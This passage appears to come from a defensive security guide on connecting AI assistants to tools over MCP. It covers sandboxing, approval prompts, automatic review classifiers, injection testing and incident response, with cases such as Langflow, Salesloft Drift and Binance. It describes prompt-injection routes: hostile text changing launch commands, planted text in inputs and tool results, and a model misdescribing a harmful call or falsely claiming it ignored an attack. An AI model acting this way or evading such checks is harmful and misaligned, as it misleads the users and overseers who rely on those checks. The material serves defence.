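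The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that IBM offered no workaround for the October flaws to operators who couldn't update. Version 1.13.0 also turned automatic login off by default. Intruder's December entry, *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), means that this version now needs an update too.

On 30 October, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed six Langflow flaws, but neither of the two critical ones from October. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768, which lets people without an account run Python code. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described further exploitation attempts in mid-October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-93674* (2026) lists another critical flaw, in versions up to 1.12.2.

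An operator who installed the July fix promptly was therefore still exposed to several serious flaws. Updating is necessary, but a tool with this record should also run in a sandbox and not be reachable from the open internet.

### The dispute over the STDIO transport

To use the STDIO transport, a platform needs a setting with the command that starts the local app. Anyone who can change that setting can choose what runs. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that this was a flaw in MCP's design and not just in the products that used it.

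OX described four kinds of attack. Some products let outsiders change the setting through a web page. Others limited which commands could run, but OX got around the limits. In some coding tools, hostile text could cause the setting to be changed, though only Windsurf required no action from the user. The fourth kind used registries, and nine of the 11 that OX tried accepted its test package.

The company ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 reports to developers. Its table of ten affected products lists LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, six others as reported and one as having a warning.

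The six platforms are firm evidence of exploitable systems, but the evidence for the larger numbers is weaker. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX found about 7,000 servers on public addresses with STDIO active and extrapolated to 200,000. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives the count as 7,374, so the estimate is about 27 times what OX found. Having STDIO active also doesn't prove that an outsider can change the start-up command, so 200,000 is a rough estimate of possible exposure.

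The 150 million downloads are not a count of installations either. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. Their total, 152 million, is probably the source of the headline figure. It would count many machines more than once, since automated systems often download the same package again and one package may download another.

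OX contacted Anthropic in January. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended, that the STDIO model was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking input. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol because the behaviour was "expected."

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because the STDIO transport exists to start programs. A developer who never lets outside input reach the start-up command doesn't have this problem. The Model Context Protocol guidance likewise states that STDIO is "not inherently vulnerable," but warns that a proxy able to start local programs can turn a browser flaw into control of the whole machine.

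OX wanted the official software kits to start only programs declared in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. This would protect products whose developers had never considered the risk. flyingpenguin adds that Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, filtered its input and was still vulnerable, which suggests that leaving the filtering to each developer works badly. Flowise's failure also suggests that a simple list of approved commands is weak, since many legitimate apps start through general-purpose programs that can run almost anything. A manifest that fixes the whole command, including its inputs, would be stronger.

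Since April, most fixes have come product by product, as with Langflow in July. The NSA's May guidance calls for both careful implementation and clearer protocol specifications. The MCP guidance recommends a sandbox for local apps but doesn't require one. A firm shouldn't wait for the dispute over responsibility to be settled. It can keep start-up commands in a list that only an administrator can edit, and let staff choose from it.

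### Six measures, in order

The first two measures below make it less likely that hostile code runs at all. The other four limit the damage if it does.

1. **Avoid general code execution.** If a tool accepts only a chart type, some labels and some numbers, the model has no way to give it a program. This removes the first route entirely for many tasks, and costs only the flexibility that general code would offer.

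2. **Validate every parameter.** The app should check each value's type, length and range, and refuse fields it doesn't expect. The NSA gives the example of a mathematical tool whose input and output both look valid, while a manipulated context setting makes it read or write files. Checking only the formula would miss this.

3. **Run without administrator rights.** The program should have its own restricted account and no permission to change the app's files. This would have prevented the LLMSmith researchers from altering an app for its later users.

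4. **Restrict files and network access.** The platform can copy in the one file that a task needs instead of sharing a whole folder. Network access should be off by default. If the program needs it, a filter outside the sandbox should permit only named destinations.

5. **Keep secrets outside.** A new program often inherits settings from the program that started it, including passwords and keys, so the platform should pass on only those it needs. One of Langflow's July flaws let a user read the server's settings and the secret that it used to sign login tokens.

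6. **Discard the environment afterwards.** Each run should start from a clean copy and end at a fixed time limit. Otherwise, one run can leave behind a program or altered file that affects the next.

### Process limits, containers and virtual machines

These three common ways to build a sandbox differ mainly in how much of the *kernel* the program shares with everything else. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files and hardware.

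| Method | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel refuses certain operations and caps memory and running time. A flaw in the kernel or a gap in the rules can let the program out. | Almost no extra computing, but precise rules take work and can break the program |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, other programs and the network. It still shares the kernel. | Usually a small amount of memory and a short start-up time, plus regular updates |
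| Virtual machine | The program gets a separate kernel. To escape, it normally has to defeat the software that runs the virtual machine. | More memory and administration, and often a slower start, though lightweight versions start quickly |

A container doesn't protect a host folder that someone has shared with it, so the settings can matter as much as the containment method. Langflow ran some MCP servers in containers, but its July flaws included incomplete checks on which host files a container could use.

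Liu and colleagues worried that traditional sandboxes were too large for lightweight apps and that strict limits could break useful functions. They suggested process limits, cloud services that run the code, or Pyodide, which runs Python inside the user's browser. A cloud service avoids much of the setup, but its provider receives the data and is another company to check.

A virtual machine is the safest choice for code that a model writes after reading text from strangers, especially if several customers share the same hardware. A well-configured container is often enough for a local app from a known publisher. Process limits are useful inside both, and may be enough on their own for a narrow tool that never runs code supplied to it.

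### What a sandbox cannot stop

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but a program with a valid token can still act on the service that accepts it. Suppose the firm runs a repository tool in a virtual machine and gives it Dana's token. Hostile code in the tool can't read the files on her laptop, but it can still change client websites if the token permits that, because the tool needs a connection to the repository and the repository accepts the token.

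Proof of possession doesn't help if the signing key is also in the sandbox. A sandbox wouldn't have protected users of the 2023 plug-ins that asked for server passwords, because the danger was to the users' servers.

A safer design keeps the token outside the sandbox in a separate program, called a *broker*. The tool sends each request to the broker, which checks it, adds the token and forwards it. Hostile code in the sandbox then can't copy the token and use it later. But while the code is running, it can still request anything the broker allows, so the broker needs narrow rules, such as letting the tool only propose changes to the bakery's site.

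If a tool may write to a public repository, hostile code can publish private data there without contacting any address that a network filter blocks. Attacks can also leave the sandbox through the tool's results. Text returned to the model may contain malicious instructions, and a file may cause harm when someone opens it on an ordinary machine.

### A charts app that runs generated code

The firm has approved the charts app as a remote service that receives nine totals. Suppose the charts company now adds a tool for custom charts. The assistant writes a short Python program, and the tool runs it on the charts company's servers. Dana wants to use the tool for a layout the standard one doesn't offer.

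The firm should first check whether the standard tool can produce a similar result. If three ordinary bar charts would serve the same purpose, the firm can keep the new tool turned off.

If Dana does need the custom layout, the next decision is where to run the program. On her laptop, hostile code could reach her files unless the firm builds a sandbox. On the charts company's servers, hostile code endangers the company and its other customers, and could alter the app that Dana uses. Running the program in her browser with Pyodide would avoid both problems, as long as the page is separate from any site where she is signed in.

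The firm keeps the remote service and asks the company how it isolates each run. A good answer might look like this, with limits that suit a small chart:

| Part of the run | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Nine whole numbers, with labels from the firm's own product list | Customers' wording never reaches the tool |
| Environment | A new virtual machine with Python and a charting library, and no administrator rights | The program can't reach other customers' data |
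| Secrets | None | The program has no token or key to steal |
| Network | Off | The program can't send the numbers elsewhere |
| Limits | Ten seconds and 500 megabytes of memory | A runaway program stops |
| Output | One bitmap image of at most two megabytes | Some other image formats can contain scripts |
| Afterwards | Delete the virtual machine | Nothing carries over to the next run |

The labels need this care because the assistant reads the complaints before it writes the program. If it copied product names from customers' emails, a sender could put hostile text in a product name. Ideally, the assistant should write the program in a conversation that contains only the totals and the approved labels.

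If hostile text influenced the program anyway, it could waste ten seconds or draw a false chart. A sandbox can't detect a bar of the wrong height, so Dana should compare the chart with the nine totals before she sends it to a client.

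## Approving, testing, logging and revoking access

Dana can catch a false chart because she has the nine totals beside it. When the platform asks her to approve a call before making it, she has less to check it against. She may see only the request, and she may have approved thirty others that day.

### What an approval can protect

Approval works when the user can tell from the screen that an action is wrong. Dana knows the bakery's address, so she would probably refuse to send its files anywhere else. But she can't tell from any screen whether the charts company keeps her numbers, or judge whether a long script is safe. Approval also covers only calls that pass through the platform. Someone who steals her token can send requests straight to the repository, and a hostile local app can read her files without waiting for a tool call, so neither triggers an approval prompt.

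Before sending a call, the platform should show the user the action, recipient, data and account involved. It should take these details from the call itself, not from the model's summary, because text that misleads the model into making a bad call can also lead it to describe that call as harmless.

| What Dana needs to see | A prompt that doesn't help | A prompt that does |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Update the website" | Propose a change to one named file, with the old and new lines |
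| Recipient | A bare phone number, or "the client" | The contact's name and full address, with a warning if the address is new |
| Data | "A summary of the complaints" | The complete text and the name of every attachment |
| Account | Nothing | Dana's repository account, bakery site only |

The platform then has to send exactly what Dana approved, and ask again if the model changes the recipient or the text. An "always allow" button should be just as specific. It can reasonably cover emails to one colleague, but letting it cover all email removes the check altogether.

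### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents, so they do read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan just because they wanted something else.

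Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

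The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so people protecting their own files might do better. But Anthropic reports that in real use, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the assistant to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox reduces approval prompts by making many actions harmless enough to run without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also does little to make the calls that worry Dana most safer, because they have to leave it to reach the mail service or the repository.

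With automatic review, a classifier checks each call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic announced in October that this mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, so a firm may be using it without having chosen it.

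The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands given to the testers, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the commands it let through, so having a tester review those commands after the classifier would have raised the total blocked from 937 to just 943. Both missed the other 110, about one in ten.

| Other evidence for automatic review | Result | Reason for caution |
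|---|---|---|
| Real sessions that a safety system had flagged, May to June 2026 | Serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones | A model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it | Anthropic had seen some of the attacks before the retest |
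| 72 prompt injection scenarios by Trajectory Labs, run ten times each | None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models | Without the classifier, only 0.09% succeeded anyway |

Anthropic sells the product and ran, commissioned or took part in all of these tests. Its announcement reports the 89% without a rate of false alarms, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, but that doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. The classifier can also be fooled, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

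Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic review for all his coding but goes back to approving each action when the work involves other teams. The design firm could similarly let the assistant read the bakery's files and draft text without asking, but require Dana's approval for anything that leaves the firm, goes live on a website, deletes data or extends a permission. If she gets only three prompts a day, she has a fair chance of reading them.

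### Testing in an isolated copy

The firm should test how a connection fails before giving it access to anything real. The test copy needs its own accounts, made-up emails and a repository without client work, and its outgoing traffic should go to a recorder instead of the internet. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) shows why this isolation matters. During its tests of MCP servers, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another shut down terminal sessions it didn't own, and a third started programs without limit.

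| Area | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Repeats the account-linking checks, including the one with a second platform | The server asks for consent again and names each platform |
| Authorisation | Requests a website that the test user may not edit, then tries an expired token and a token for another service | The server refuses all three and records why |
| Hostile text | Runs a published test suite, then the firm's own tasks with planted text in mail, files and tool results | No planted text causes a call, and no marked private value leaves |
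| Containment | Runs a harmless program that looks for a marker file outside its folder and contacts a test address | It reaches neither |

When testing how a model handles hostile text, the tester should check the model's tool calls and the recorded traffic, not its answer. The answer can include a claim that the model ignored a suspicious email when it has already sent the file the attacker wanted.

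AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks used to evaluate CaMeL, is a sensible first test suite. MCPSecBench is a benchmark built from a catalogue of known MCP threats, and PortSwigger's free Web Security Academy covers flaws in MCP servers. Developers can train models and filters on any public suite, so a good score may partly reflect that training. The firm therefore also needs its own test cases, based on the emails it receives.

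The firm should repeat the tests after any change to the app, its tool descriptions, the model, the permissions or the platform's settings. A new model mainly calls for the hostile-text tests, and a new permission for the authorisation tests. Some changes are hard to notice. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned servers silently pulled in new dependencies, meaning other people's code that a program needs to run. For a local app, the firm should therefore pin every dependency as well as the app, or store a complete copy of the app and its dependencies.

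### Flaws in 118 MCP servers

In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues published the results of a search for tools that don't enforce the limits implied by their own descriptions. A tool may describe an input as a file inside the workspace, for example, and still open files elsewhere. They started from a public dataset and narrowed it down:

| Stage | Servers or projects left |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 13,875 |
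| GitHub projects with at least ten stars, after removing archived projects, clients and duplicates | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Offered at least one tool that the software recognised | 1,404 |
| Installed properly and listed their tools | 482 |
| Ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| Completed at least one call successfully | 273 |

The testing software, ToFu, read the description of each input and chose suitable checks from a set of 74. It then sent each tool altered inputs for 60 seconds, a method called *fuzzing*. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but most of these flaws don't cause crashes because the tool does something it shouldn't and reports success. A language model helped choose the checks and the starting inputs but didn't judge the results.

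ToFu reported 508 possible flaws on 147 servers. The researchers checked the reports by reproducing the flaws, reading the code and considering what each server was for, so a tool made to run scripts didn't count as flawed for running them. They rejected 103 reports and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 flaws, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers.

| Flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Input returned in the output without making it safe to display | 115 |
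| Files read or written outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Input that can forge or garble log entries | 58 |
| Requests to addresses the tool should refuse | 7 |
| Data leaks | 5 |
| System commands built from untrusted input | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

The output and log flaws make up about two-thirds of the total and are usually less serious than the rest. The 118 servers are 43% of the 273, but that share can't be generalized to all MCP servers because the sample contains only open-source projects that ran without much setup. Many servers were excluded because they needed an account or an outside service, as a mail connector does.

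The study also assumes that the attacker already controls the tool's inputs, so a real attack may need a further step. The assumption is sensible for app developers, because Ananto and colleagues showed on six agent frameworks that a person who supplies text to the model can dictate the exact inputs of a tool call.

Five other ways of checking the same 273 servers gave different results. Each flagged between 46 and 119 servers, and together they flagged 198 different servers. Many of the differences arose because the tools measure different things, such as risky words in a description or untidy code. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky and the researchers found those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% in its lowest risk band. Buyers who see a score should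 ask what the scanner examined and whether anyone has read the source code.

### How to read a clean result

A clean test result means little if the test never reached the part that could fail. On one server, ToFu ran all 123 tools, but only one ever succeeded because the rest failed at login. The tester should first confirm that each tool can complete an ordinary request.

A single run can also miss flaws. Ananto and colleagues repeated the full search three times with the same settings and found 436, 428 and 427 possible flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three runs. Of the 253 confirmed flaws, 22 appeared only in longer runs, after the search had spent between 111 seconds and 70 minutes on a tool.

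Tests of a model need some arithmetic as well. Suppose hostile text succeeds with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

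To reduce that 63% to 1%, the firm would need a failure rate of about 0.01%, and roughly 30,000 trials without a failure to support it. No small firm will run that many, so removing permissions is a better option than adding trials. Sign-in tests need only a handful of trials, because a server that refuses an expired token under a fixed rule will refuse the next one too.

The Trajectory Labs test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, so the upper limit on the attack success rate depends on how similar the runs of each scenario were. The limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, and about 4% if all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way. The true value is probably somewhere between, and it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

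Attackers' attempts also depend on each other. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, then reuse the successful text against every firm with the same setup. Sending the same email 100 times to an assistant that always ignores it gains nothing. The 63% helps in judging how much a clean test proves, but it doesn't predict what will happen to Dana.

### A log that helps afterwards

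The repository's log entry for the bakery edit names Dana, the assistant, the token and the change. To find out what prompted the change, the firm also needs a log from the platform, with these items for each call:

- identifiers of the emails, files and tool results that the model had read before the call
- the version of the app and of its tool description
- the person or automatic rule that approved the call, and what the approval screen showed
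- the outcome, including calls that the platform blocked

No app should be able to edit this log. The platform also has to store inputs so that they can't be mistaken for separate entries. ToFu found 58 log flaws caused by failing to do this.

Many products delete logs after 30 or 90 days. The intruders behind the Salesloft Drift and Binance thefts got in months before they took anything, so short retention could have erased the records of how either attack began. Keeping logs for a year is safer. Logs that identify private mail need their own access limits because attackers may want to steal them too.

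### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift powers an AI chatbot used on many company websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the account or the cloud environment, or why the tokens were there.

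*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), traces what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. According to SC Media, the theft affected more than 700 organisations. The thief didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick the chatbot's model. No approval screen would have appeared, because the tokens were valid and the requests didn't come through the chatbot.

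A firm in a customer's position should respond in this order:

1. **Stop calls.** Somebody turns off the connection at once, even if the evidence is thin. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Google later disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, its office suite.

2. **Revoke tokens.** The firm does this at the service that accepts them, and includes refresh tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the theft began.

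3. **Preserve records.** The firm copies the logs before anyone cleans up, and doesn't delete the app's account if its history would go too. The Drift thief deleted the query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues report that the logs survived.

4. **Find affected accounts.** The firm lists everything the tokens could reach and searches the exposed data for other credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025).

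5. **Notify.** The message should state what the thief took and what the reader needs to do. Salesloft's alert of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard on 23 August that it was a victim. It then told its own affected customers by email and through notices in its dashboard, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

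6. **Review before reconnecting.** The firm should know how the thief got the tokens, reduce the permissions and repeat the tests. Salesforce and Salesloft restored their connection on 7 September.

Salesloft at first underestimated the reach of the theft, indicating that it didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. By 28 August, Google had confirmed that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. If the design firm's charts company reports a break-in, the firm should start by assuming the same about every token stored with or connected to that company, and narrow the assumption later.

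### What Binance found about its AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

- In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
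- In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers.

*Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the withdrawals in the Binance attack continued for nearly four hours. Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

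According to these findings, the AI tool had a definite role in one step, the attackers' move from one engineer's computer to two others. Constantin doesn't specify which permissions the tool had, or whether the attackers misled its model or simply used it as the engineer could. The remedy depends on these details, because better resistance to hostile text wouldn't stop an attacker signed in as a member of staff.

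In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber expert treats the theft as a sign of wider failures in how companies secure AI at work. Landymore's (2026) headline for *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* attributes the hack to "vibe coding", which means having AI write software with little human review. The findings Constantin reports involve infected downloads, stolen credentials and an internal tool, but no flaw in AI-written code.

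The June infection is the most relevant part for a small firm. Binance replaced the computer and the credentials, as firms usually do, but the attackers still had the information they had gathered. After an incident, a small firm should also work out what the intruder could have read about its staff and clients, and warn anyone the intruder might approach next.

### Revoking access on an ordinary day

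The firm will revoke access more often after departures than after break-ins. It needs a list of connections showing each one's owner, permissions and date of last use. Every three months, somebody should remove unused connections. On the day a contractor leaves, the firm closes the contractor's accounts and revokes every connection made through them, along with any shared key the contractor could have copied.

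Removing an app from the chat platform may delete only the platform's copy of the token. Some services also accept a token until it expires without checking with the authorisation server, so a ten-minute token could work for up to ten minutes after the firm revokes it. The firm can test how long access lasts by disconnecting the assistant from its test account and then trying the old token. If the token still works an hour later, the firm should find the setting at the repository that revokes it, so that staff don't have to search for it during a theft.
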